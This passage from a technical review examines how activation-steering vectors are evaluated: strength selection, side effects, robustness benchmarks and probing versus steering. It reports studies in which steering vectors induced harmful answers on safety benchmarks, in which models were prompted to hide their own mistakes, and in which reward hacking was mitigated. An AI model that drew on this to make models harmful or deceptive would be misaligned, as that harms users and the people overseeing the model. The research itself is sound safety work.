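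Separate test data has a drawback when the sets are small. *AxBench* chooses among 14 factors using only five instructions, and an unlucky choice lowers the score on the other five. This hurts methods that work only within a narrow range of strengths, but it doesn't affect prompting. The scores in *AxBench* therefore measure how well a vector works after a small amount of tuning, while best-of-grid scores are closer to what the vector could do if somebody already knew the right setting.

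Testing on new instructions also can't correct for a flaw in the judge. If the judge gives high scores to answers that mention the concept crudely, the search will select a strength that produces them, and the same judge will score them highly again on the test set. Using a different judge for the final score would help.

Braun and colleagues avoid most of the problem by choosing layers in advance and plotting the results at every strength. The plots show how wide the useful range of strengths is and where quality begins to fall. They did not search for the best layer, so their results might understate what the vectors can do.

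Selection affects quoted examples as well as scores. Turner and colleagues report that they tried different pairs of words until the steering worked, generated three completions for each, and printed the most compelling one. They also fixed their sampling settings before the experiments and checked that the results held with other random seeds.

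## Measuring what steering damages

Testing a chosen strength on new inputs gives a fair estimate of how much a vector changes the target behaviour, but it doesn't measure what the model loses at that strength. A vector that makes a model more honest may also make it worse at exam questions. Researchers have to measure both effects at the same layer and strength to judge whether the gain is worth the loss.

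Researchers noticed this damage early. By 2024, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had found that steering worsened answers to difficult chat questions, in some cases by as much as halving the compute used to pre-train the model would. Von Rütte and colleagues had found that steering made models worse at predicting good-quality text. Many steering papers still reported only successes, and critics began to recommend running at least small versions of standard benchmarks on every steered model.

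### Effect–cost curves

Measuring each vector at only one strength is not enough for a fair comparison, because the researcher may have applied one vector more strongly. Suppose vector A raises an honesty score by 40 points and lowers a knowledge test score by 10, while vector B raises the honesty score by 25 and lowers the knowledge score by 3. If A at a lower strength also raises the honesty score by 25 points but lowers the knowledge score by only 1, A is the better choice, even though it did more damage in the first comparison.

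Researchers can compare steering methods by plotting a curve of effect against loss for each one. They run the model at a series of steering strengths, including zero, and measure the target behaviour and the loss at each strength. Each strength gives one point, with loss on the horizontal axis and effect on the vertical axis. If one method's curve lies above another's at every level of loss, that method is better. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much loss the user will accept.

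*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests a simple way to pick a point on the curve. The researcher finds the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then looks below that limit for the strength that makes the concept most frequent within a fixed quality budget. *How Far Can You Steer?* gives an exact rule for such a budget. It protects three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). Let Lₖ(α) be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k at strength α. The worst of the three is

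C(α) = min over k of Lₖ(α),

and a strength is allowed under a budget ε only if C(α) ≥ −ε. The rule selects the allowed strength with the largest effect, or zero if no other strength qualifies. That strength then stays fixed for a test on new questions.

Across four models and seven behaviours, the effects on the target behaviour carried over to new questions with a rank correlation of 0.945. Staying within the budget was harder. With a budget of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the selected non-zero strengths both changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget on new questions. The share rose to 72.7% with a budget of 3 points and 76.8% with 5.

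Sample size probably explains some of the failures at the 1-point budget. Suppose steering turns 3% of a model's answers from wrong to right and another 3% from right to wrong, so the true loss is zero. With 1,500 questions, about the size of these tests, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy still extends more than one point below zero, and that steering strength fails. Testing against a strict budget therefore requires many more questions than testing against a loose one.

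The minimum text quality an evaluation requires can also affect how methods compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's percentage gain over the unsteered model at several minimum quality levels. When the minimum rose from 75 to 90 on a test of steering towards emotions, the gain fell by 94 points for contrastive activation addition and by 64 for the paper's own method. One of the weakest methods lost nothing, because its text already met the stricter standard. A method's gain can therefore hold steady as the minimum rises because its vector does very little.

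### What each measure of damage misses

Perplexity is the easiest measure to use. The steered model's perplexity on good existing text shows whether its predictions have become worse, although successful steering can also raise perplexity. For example, a model steered away from toxic language should have higher perplexity on toxic text. The unsteered model's perplexity on the steered model's output shows how unusual that output is. But unusual text isn't necessarily bad, and repetitive text can have low perplexity, as it did in the tests on summaries.

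Coherence ratings from an LLM judge detect broken sentences and loops, much like the fluency score in *AxBench*, but not fluent answers that are wrong. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty by ordinary addition. The steered model's average coherence rating was 89 out of 100, compared with 95 for an unsteered model with an honest prompt, but its accuracy on MMLU fell by about 13 points at the same setting.

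Knowledge benchmarks detect that kind of loss, but they usually require only a one-letter answer, so a model that starts repeating itself in the second paragraph of a longer answer can still score well. Chat benchmarks test longer answers. In MT-Bench, an LLM judge rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge chooses between the steered and unsteered models' answers, so a win rate below 50% for the steered model indicates damage. Both benchmarks share the weaknesses of LLM judges. Adding benchmarks helps, but no set detects all damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering strengths that passed all three protected benchmarks could still reduce performance on other tests.

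Refusal of harmful requests needs a separate test, whatever the vector is for. A coherence rating can't replace it, because a clear refusal and a fluent harmful answer can both score highly.

A vector may also change behaviours unrelated to ability. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered around 50 of the behaviours, one at a time, at five strengths that left the text intact. A judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours, and they took the slope of each behaviour's score against steering strength as the side effect.

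Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, but in the two larger models the strongest tenth exceeded 0.75 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so word count alone does not explain this pattern.

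Many researchers check for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. This works poorly, partly because side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering in either direction had a significant effect, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both effects when they differ. The best variant explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict the effect on refusal either.

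Ong and colleagues got better results by forecasting side effects from the unsteered model's hidden states. Their forecast correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease for 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as large. This is accurate enough to help decide which behaviours to test first, but the tests are still necessary.

### SteeringSafety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for the side effects of steering that matter for safety. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on harmfulness, hallucination and bias, then measured changes outside the steered area. Their 17 datasets also cover reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattery.

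The comparison included contrastive activation addition (CAA) and four other methods. PCA adds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, and LAT adds vectors at a series of layers. DIM and ACE both remove the hidden state's component along a difference-of-means direction, and ACE also adds a fixed offset.

The benchmark's measure of unintended change is called entanglement. If yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and n datasets lie outside the target area, then

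E = √((1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)²).

Squaring prevents rises and falls from cancelling. Changes of 6, −8, 0 and 0 points average only −0.5, but E is 5. An improvement raises E as much as a loss of the same size, so E measures how much else changed, not how much harm the steering did. E also doesn't show how the change was distributed. With 16 datasets, E is 5 whether one score falls by 20 points and the rest stay the same, or all 16 shift by 5 points.

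Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most. The highest entanglement for any area was above 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. For reasoning, it was below 2% in every case, so a researcher who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects. The direction of the changes was also hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from inventing facts, it contradicted the supplied text less often with PCA but more often with CAA.

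They summarise the trade-off by dividing the improvement on the target by E. The table gives this ratio for hallucination and bias.

| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Hallucination: Llama | Hallucination: Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Bias: Llama | Bias: Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.32 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.23 | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
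| LAT | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.71 | 0.57 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |

No method is best throughout. E can't be negative, so a negative ratio means steering made the target behaviour worse. Most ratios for hallucination are below 1, so other behaviours typically changed more than the target did.

A high ratio can come from a very small effect. An improvement of 2 points with an E of 0.25 gives a ratio of 8, while an improvement of 20 points with an E of 5 gives a ratio of 4. LAT has the highest ratio in the table, but its absolute effect on bias was low. A curve of effect against damage would show the difference. Herbster and colleagues also point out that the benchmark doesn't score coherence, so some of the measured changes could come from the text becoming incoherent.

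### FaithSteer-BENCH

A developer who deploys a steered model will probably not adjust the strength for every kind of prompt. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one strength for each method and model, chosen on separate data and kept fixed for all later tests. It tests four methods on six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice behaviour datasets. The methods are CAA, inference-time intervention (which in this benchmark adds a vector from a linear classifier) and two versions of PCA.

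A combination of model and method must meet requirements for control, utility and robustness. For control, the average probability of the matching answer must rise by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, with further limits on accuracy and on variation between inputs. For utility, accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points. For robustness, the probability of the matching answer must keep at least 80% of its normal value under every stress test. The stress tests relabel the options from letters to numbers, assign the model a role, add a conflicting instruction, translate the questions into Chinese, or encode them in Base64, which turns text into letters, digits and symbols. Another test builds the vector from only 5–15% of the training pairs.

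The methods differed greatly in their cost to general ability. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | RACE (reading) | MMLU (knowledge) | OpenBookQA (science) | GLUE (language) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CAA | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Inference-time intervention | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| PCA | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |

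The rule for choosing the strength was based only on the target behaviour, so PCA and inference-time intervention might have done much less damage at a lower strength. *FaithSteer-BENCH* lists as a limitation that testing one strength can't show the whole trade-off.

The full set of requirements was hard to meet. On the refusal dataset, where the aim was to make refusal more likely, none of the eight reported combinations of method and model passed the control test. CAA passed the utility test in all four models, and inference-time intervention passed it in none. The thresholds explain some of the failures. Without steering, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the refusing answer a probability of 0.65, so the probability had to reach 0.80 to pass, and CAA raised it to 0.77.

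Only CAA in Gemma-7B passed the robustness test, and this result is misleading. On Base64 questions, every combination gave the matching answer a probability close to 0.5, as guessing between two options would, probably because the models couldn't read the questions. The share retained was then roughly 0.5 divided by the steered score on normal questions, so a higher normal score meant a lower share. With CAA, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 0.77 to 0.51 and kept 66%, while Gemma-7B went from 0.58 to 0.48 and kept 83%. Gemma-7B passed because its steered score on normal questions was lower, even though CAA had raised that score by slightly more than in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

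The milder stress tests are more informative. Assigning a role or relabelling the options changed the probability by −0.05 to +0.13 on the refusal dataset, and by as much as −0.15 on the hallucination dataset. Steering was somewhat fragile under these changes but usually didn't fail completely.

### Effects far outside a narrow domain

Side-effect tests normally cover only behaviours that someone thought to list, but a vector could also affect behaviours that have little to do with its source. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code can start behaving badly on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors taken from narrowly fine-tuned models have the same effect on a model whose weights have not changed.

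In Qwen3.5-27B, a vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code led to harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, though almost none of the categories involved programming. The steered model answered harmfully on 23% of the prompts in one benchmark and 35% in the other, compared with none before steering. The effect also appeared in the five other models Cao and colleagues tested. A control vector, made in the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code, produced no harmful answers, and nearly all of its answers were coherent, so the harm doesn't come from injecting just any fine-tuning vector. But a vector from a narrow task needs testing outside that task, including tests of refusal.

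This study also shows that a model can appear safe because steering has broken it. Cao and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it is also coherent. In one sweep over strengths, the rate of harmful answers was 0.3% at the lowest strength, 37% at a middle one and 0% at the highest. Average coherence at the lowest strength was 94 out of 100, so the model was still behaving normally. At the highest strength it was 4, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Anyone who tested only that strength and measured only harmful answers would have called the vector safe.

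### Steering only where it is needed

One reply to these results is that much of the damage comes from how researchers apply a vector. Plain addition shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, including tokens that already show the behaviour and tokens where the behaviour isn't relevant.

Siu and colleagues provide some support for this. Their standard procedure discards settings that greatly change the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests. Without that check, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which injects the vector only when the hidden state resembles a chosen condition. This generally kept the effect and reduced entanglement compared with steering without the check. It worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary requests used to set the condition.

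Other methods change the intervention. *GAPS* (2026) points out that conditional methods add the whole vector whenever they are active, so it instead selects individual coordinates of the hidden state to steer at each generation step. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) keeps the length of the hidden state fixed and looks for the least disruptive change that gives the required alignment with the steering direction. *Don't Lose Focus* reports that its modified method keeps over 95% of the original method's effect and loses less than 10% on general benchmarks.

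A threshold is a simpler way to be selective. Let p = v·h be the component of the hidden state along a unit vector v. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares three operations:

addition: p′ = p + s

cap: p′ = min(p, τ)

floor: p′ = max(p, τ)

If three tokens have components of −1, 0.5 and 3, adding 2 gives 1, 2.5 and 5. A floor of 1 gives 1, 1 and 3, leaving the last token unchanged. Raising the floor strengthens the effect but also alters more tokens.

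Herbster and colleagues get their threshold m from a logistic-regression classifier, which they train on the hidden states of honest and dishonest answers. Tokens with p ≥ m stay as they are. For the others, target steering moves p to a fixed value on the honest side, and mirror steering uses

p′ = p + 2α(m − p).

With m = 0 and α = 1, a component of −1 becomes 1 and a component of −0.1 becomes 0.1, so tokens just below the threshold hardly change. The honesty tests used α = 4, which would change −1 to 7, so mirror steering can still change some tokens a lot.

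These tests used a system prompt with instructions to hide a mistake the model had made. A judge scored the model's answers to a user affected by the mistake for honesty and coherence. Without steering, the Llama model scored 82.2% on MMLU.

| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Llama MMLU | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 94 | 95 |
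| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 31 | 94 |
| Uniform addition | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 80 | 93 |
| Target steering | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 66 | 92 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 54 | 93 |

The three methods barely differ in coherence, but they do differ in MMLU scores. Although target steering is selective, it lowered Llama's score by about 16 points, more than uniform addition did. Herbster and colleagues found that tokens from ordinary prompts lay near or below the honesty threshold in this model, so the method was steering text that needed no correction. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, so neutral text would not necessarily fall on the honest side. In Qwen3.6-27B, target steering towards honesty lowered the score by at most 0.6 points. It would be sensible to check how much ordinary text falls below a threshold before using it.

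Mirror steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by only about 3 points, but it also restored less honesty, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal effect. MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, comes closer. At the same settings, uniform addition raised Llama's MASK score from 53.6% to 77.1%, and mirror steering to 75.5%. Mirror steering therefore had nearly the same effect while lowering MMLU by 3 points instead of 13, which is good evidence that selective steering can reduce the damage.

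Target and mirror steering had a larger advantage over uniform addition on toxicity, a trait that Herbster and colleagues had not used while developing the methods. When Llama was given a system prompt to be abusive, uniform addition raised its non-toxicity score from 20 to 85 out of 100. At the same strength but a slightly later layer, the AlpacaEval win rate with uniform addition was only 6%. Target and mirror steering raised the non-toxicity score to 83 and 79, and their win rates were between 44% and 53% at every strength tested.

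Some of the damage appeared only in longer conversations. When Llama had to comfort a distressed user over ten turns, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform addition. It rose less under target steering and stayed stable under mirror steering.

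## Linear probing and injection compared on the same hidden states

Target and mirror steering move hidden states along the direction a classifier uses to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. This assumes that a direction that detects a behaviour will also control it. Several groups have tested this assumption by reading and changing the hidden states of the same models, and it often fails. Some vectors also steer a model well from a layer where the usual tools can't read the answer.

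### Recoverable and effective are different properties

Let h be a hidden state at some layer and F the rest of the model after that layer. A successful probe shows that some function g recovers a label z from the hidden states of new texts, so that g(h) ≈ z. This result does not involve F. A successful injection shows that F(h + αv) differs from F(h) in the intended way, and this result does not depend on what h contained beforehand.

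A probe can decode the toy model's third coordinate, but changing that coordinate has no effect because the output layer doesn't use it. A coordinate can also affect the output without being useful to a probe. If the first coordinate equaled 1 in every text, a probe couldn't predict anything from it, but adding to it would still make the first token more likely.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) further divide decodability into weak and strong. A label is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new examples like those it was trained on, and strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate when researchers change the inputs that determine the label. Their model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and the label is the fraction of the task remaining. A probe at the first layer predicted it almost perfectly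 (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). But when the researchers changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", the probe's output hardly changed, even though the robot was no longer following the instruction. Training on such swaps fixed this, but R² fell to 0.33.

They also injected the first probe's direction. The smallest change that raises a probe's reading by Δ is

h′ = h + (Δ/‖w‖²)w,

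because then w·h′ = w·h + Δ. The reading at the injected layer rises by construction. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's movements did not come to resemble those from further along in the task. However, this direction came from the probe that ignored the instruction, and the push was only as large as the formula requires. A larger push, or the direction from the better probe, might have worked.

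### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy can come from its training rather than from the hidden states. Suppose the hidden state identifies the country in a question, and a researcher trains a large neural network to predict the capital from it. The network can memorise that France goes with Paris, so its accuracy shows only that the state contains "France", not that the model has retrieved "Paris".

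Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each input a random label, keeps that label wherever the input appears, and trains an identical probe to predict it. The model has no reason to represent random labels, so any success must come from the probe's own capacity. The useful figure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

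A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained small neural networks to predict an object's colour from the hidden states of six models. The right colour was among the networks' ten best guesses 82–88% of the time, but control networks trained on shuffled colours scored 88–99%. The task has only about eight colours, so ten guesses cover nearly all of them. Without the control, the 82–88% scores would have looked like clear evidence that all six models represent colour. The test doesn't show that the models fail to represent colour either, because the control scores leave almost no room for a higher score.

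Nadaf tested the networks only on inputs they had not seen in training, so memorised labels couldn't help. The control therefore mainly measures how well a probe can do by learning which answers are common.

### The linear accessibility profile

Billa compared probing, the logit lens and injection on short completions in Gemma-2-2B, including sums, geography and sequences such as the months. For each type of prompt, Billa chose one target answer, such as "9" for sums or "November" for sequences. The steering vector was the mean hidden state for prompts with that answer minus the mean for prompts with other answers. Billa added this vector to the hidden states of the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose.

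A logistic-regression probe classified more than 93% of held-out prompts correctly at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. The table shows the rise in probability at the layer each method would select.

| Prompts | Best layer found by search | Layer with highest lens accuracy | Layer with highest probe accuracy | Always the second-last layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 |
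| Sums | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

The probe was a very poor guide for sequences but a reasonable one for sums. Its 93% accuracy on sequences is also less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts have "November" as their answer. If the probe had to separate the same two groups as the steering vector, as Billa's explanation suggests, always answering "not November" would be 98% accurate. The same strategy would be 88% accurate for sums and 90% accurate for geography.

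The lens did much better, although these results exclude the final layer, where its readings are unreliable in this model. Always steering at the second-last layer did nearly as well, because both lens accuracy and steering effects rise with depth. Depth explains only part of this relationship, since their correlation across layers was still 0.51 after Billa controlled for it.

Lens accuracy can help predict which concepts one can steer. Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and could test steering on 24 of them. The families had similar numbers of prompts for each answer and used consistent templates. In five models, a family's highest lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lens accuracy for continents peaked at 70%, and steering raised the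 target's probability by 0.77. Lens accuracy in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.85, so a small model can be used to screen concepts for a larger one.

Billa calls the set of measurements at each layer a linear accessibility profile. Besides lens accuracy, it includes sensitivity to random disturbances and the accuracy gained by passing the hidden state through a small trained nonlinear network before the output layer. For sequences, this network was 91% accurate at layer 5, while the lens had zero accuracy until layer 18. Billa infers that difference-of-means steering should fail wherever only the network succeeds, and that no steering method can work where both the network and the lens fail.

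### Why output alignment predicts steering

Let uₜ be the output layer's weights for token t. Ignoring normalisation, the logit of t is uₜ·h for the final hidden state h. Suppose the experimenter injects a vector d late enough that the remaining layers add roughly what they would have added anyway. The final state then shifts by αd, and

change in the logit of t ≈ α(uₜ·d).

In this experiment d is a difference of means, so

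uₜ·d = uₜ·h̄(prompts with answer t) − uₜ·h̄(other prompts).

The right-hand side is the logit lens's average score for t on prompts where t is correct, minus its average score for t on the other prompts. If the lens scores t much higher where t is correct, adding d raises t's logit. If the lens gives t the same score on every prompt, adding d does not directly raise that logit, even if a probe separates the two groups well. Softmax depends on differences between logits, so to make t more likely, d also has to raise t's logit more than it raises those of competing tokens.

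Steering barely worked for the even-or-odd family, where this alignment is missing. The family's lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B peaked at 27%, higher than for most families, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. When Billa passed the steering vector itself through the output layer, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above the target.

Alignment is probably not the full explanation, though. Billa also measured it directly, as the target's score in that projection. This score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models, while lens accuracy reached 0.86 to 0.90 in the same models. If the derivation were a complete explanation, the direct measure should do at least as well as lens accuracy.

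A floor effect also inflates the headline correlations. Many families have lens accuracy and steering effects near zero, which raises the correlation without showing that the lens can rank the concepts that do respond to steering. Among families with lens accuracy above 10%, about a dozen per model, the correlation was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B. In a comparison of prompt families with different formats and numbers of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The lens is therefore better at predicting whether a vector will work than how well, and the strongest results come from concepts that Billa had carefully matched.

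Refusal has no single correct next token, so Billa instead measured how well the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests separated along the refusal direction. Across eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. A measure much like a probe's accuracy can therefore help predict the steering effect for some behaviours, although in this model's first few layers the groups separated fairly well and steering had no useful effect.

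### The steerability–decodability matrix

Nadaf mostly found tasks that function vectors could steer but the logit lens could not decode, after expecting to find many with the opposite pattern. The study tested 12 tasks, such as plurals, capitals and first letters, with eight wordings each, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Nadaf computed each function vector by subtracting the mean final hidden state of prompts without examples from that of prompts with five examples. Nadaf then injected the vector into prompts without examples at various layers and strengths.

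Nadaf counts a task as steerable in a model if accuracy after injection exceeds 10%. The task counts as decodable if, at some layer of an unsteered run, the lens ranks the answer's first token in its top ten for more than 10% of inputs. Nadaf applies these criteria to 72 combinations of task and model.

| | Lens succeeds | Lens fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steering succeeds | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

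Probing and steering agreed in 59 of the 72 cases, but some disagreements were very large. Steering the base Llama model to name capitals reached 88% accuracy with the best wording, while the lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama, the figures were 96% and 4.7%.

The ten-to-three split depends on how steering is scored. The steering scores behind it match the best of the eight wordings, although Nadaf defines steerability by the average. With the averages, which the study also reports, the counts would be nine and eight. That comparison would be somewhat unfair to steering, because the lens scores also appear to come from the best wording. Three of the eight decodable tasks that resist steering by this measure are sentiment reversals, where the lens only has to distinguish positive from negative. Still, decodable tasks that resist steering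 are rare here only if steering success is defined generously.

Nadaf also states that steering accuracy was at least as high as lens accuracy on every task and model, but the full results contain exceptions. In the base Mistral model, the lens had the correct Spanish translation in its top ten for every word, while steering accuracy was 92%.

To see whether the lens was too crude, Nadaf tried two stronger decoders. One was a tuned lens, which applies a trained correction to each layer's hidden state before the output layer. Nadaf's version only rescales and shifts each coordinate. It recovered one of the 14 steerable cases that the lens had missed (this part of the study counts 14, not ten), with a small rise from 4.7% to 12.8%. The low recovery is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a tuned lens that Billa trained on 100 million tokens raised geography accuracy at one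 layer of Gemma-2-2B from 26% to 70%.

The other decoder, the small neural network with a control task, recovered five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, it had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens. In the base Llama model, it recovered capitals 40% of the time from layer 2, compared with 12.5% for the control.

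Nadaf treats the remaining five as cases that no tested decoder can read, but three of them come from the colour task, where the control score makes the test uninformative. The network's failures are also poor evidence that the information is absent, because it scored 0% on plurals in both Gemma models, where the plain logit lens reached 80% and 90%. It had to choose from the entire vocabulary, and most of the plurals in the test had probably never appeared in its training data.

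### Why the two studies disagree

Billa's account implies that injecting a difference of means should fail at layers where the lens reads nothing, but Nadaf injected differences of means at such layers and they worked. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, so the choice of models can't be the main reason for the conflict.

Billa's vector for "Spanish" has to make one fixed token more likely on every prompt, and it can affect the output layer directly if injected late in the model. Nadaf's vector for capitals has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it cannot contain the answer. It has to trigger a computation on the input, and must be injected early enough for later layers to carry out that computation. The derivation above assumes that the injection doesn't change how those layers behave, which is false for a vector that works by changing their behavior.

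Several of Nadaf's results fit this explanation. For plurals in the base Llama model, the best injection layer averaged 8, but the lens could not decode the answers until layer 24. The typical gap across tasks and models was 12 layers. When Nadaf passed the vectors through the output layer, on average only 0.3–3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any input. The vectors that Todd and colleagues decoded did usually favour the right kind of word, but vectors made to reproduce those preferences mostly did not work. The vectors also kept most of their effect when the prompt was reworded, losing two to six percentage points on average.

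A further difference is that Nadaf applied the lens to runs without examples, in which the model usually fails. In seven of the ten steerable but undecodable cases, the unsteered model answered correctly less than 10% of the time. The lens tends to reveal answers that the model is about to give, so it has little to reveal in such runs. Billa's results show the same dependence. Lens accuracy was 47–95%, depending on the type of prompt, when Gemma-2-2B answered correctly, and 0–17% when it answered incorrectly. A lens failure before injection therefore doesn't show that the answer stays undecodable after injection.

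Nadaf checked this by also applying the lens to steered runs. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, lens accuracy for colours rose from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, it stayed below 8% for capitals. Nadaf interprets this difference as a sign that function vectors work by different mechanisms in the two model families.

A simpler reason may be that the two tests score answers differently. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so if a steered Llama writes "Paris" as its next token, "Paris" should also be the lens's top token there. But Nadaf's steering score accepts the answer anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens test requires one particular first token. A model that writes "the city of Paris" passes the steering test and may fail the lens test. It may also fail if it writes "Paris" after a space and the lens test requires the version without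 one, because tokenizers treat these as different tokens. Billa had to fix a similar mismatch before digits in Mistral would score properly. The largest gaps in the matrix may therefore come largely from scoring. The 12-layer delay is safer evidence, because it comes from tasks on which the lens eventually succeeds.

Neither study injects an answer vector and a task vector into the same prompts, which would be the most direct test. For now, lens accuracy is a sensible guide to choosing vectors that push a model towards a known token, but low lens accuracy is not a good reason to reject a vector that is supposed to trigger a task.

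### Decodable directions that steer weakly

Researchers usually want to steer behaviours that are less clear-cut than capitals and plurals. In four studies from 2026, directions that seemed promising for detecting a behaviour gave weak or ambiguous control over it.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes on medical exam questions. Liu targeted "overthinking," where the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 combinations of steering vectors, layers and strengths, and none reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it was −0.002.

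That correlation is a poor test of whether good decoding predicts good steering, because the probe decoded poorly. Always guessing the more common type of error would be right 66.7% of the time, and the probe's accuracy falls to 62.3% when both types are weighted equally. A probe that separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy provides a better test. Steering on that contrast changed the model's accuracy by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

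A refusal vector worked in the same code, and some of the medical vectors changed 38–56% of the model's answers, often for the worse, so a broken injection doesn't explain the failure. Liu found that the overthinking direction overlapped heavily with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers, so steering along it may disturb reasoning that the model needs. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Timing may also matter, because a hidden state that encodes how an answer went wrong may not contain a way to prevent the error. Liu's probe read the last token of a finished answer, and a similar probe at the end of the question barely beat chance.

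The probe was still useful without steering. When Liu used a related probe to withhold the 40% of answers it rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) found that steering for empathy had a real but partial effect. Jisun built directions from supportive messages that people had rated for emotional warmth and for understanding of the other person's situation. Both qualities were decodable in three models, even after Jisun removed what a simple measure of the wording could explain. Adding the warmth direction raised a classifier's warmth score in Qwen by 0.29 points on a 0–2 scale. This closed about 26% of the natural gap in warmth between Qwen's replies to emotional and neutral prompts, compared with 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma.

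These percentages may slightly understate the vector's effect, because most test prompts were emotional and the models' ordinary replies were already warm. They may also overstate it, since the classifier learned from the same dataset that supplied the direction. The understanding direction had no visible effect on the understanding score, but Jisun doesn't count this as a failure of steering. The classifier could not reliably distinguish hand-written pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in understanding, so it might have missed a real change. Many steering studies would benefit from testing their classifiers this way before reporting a null result.

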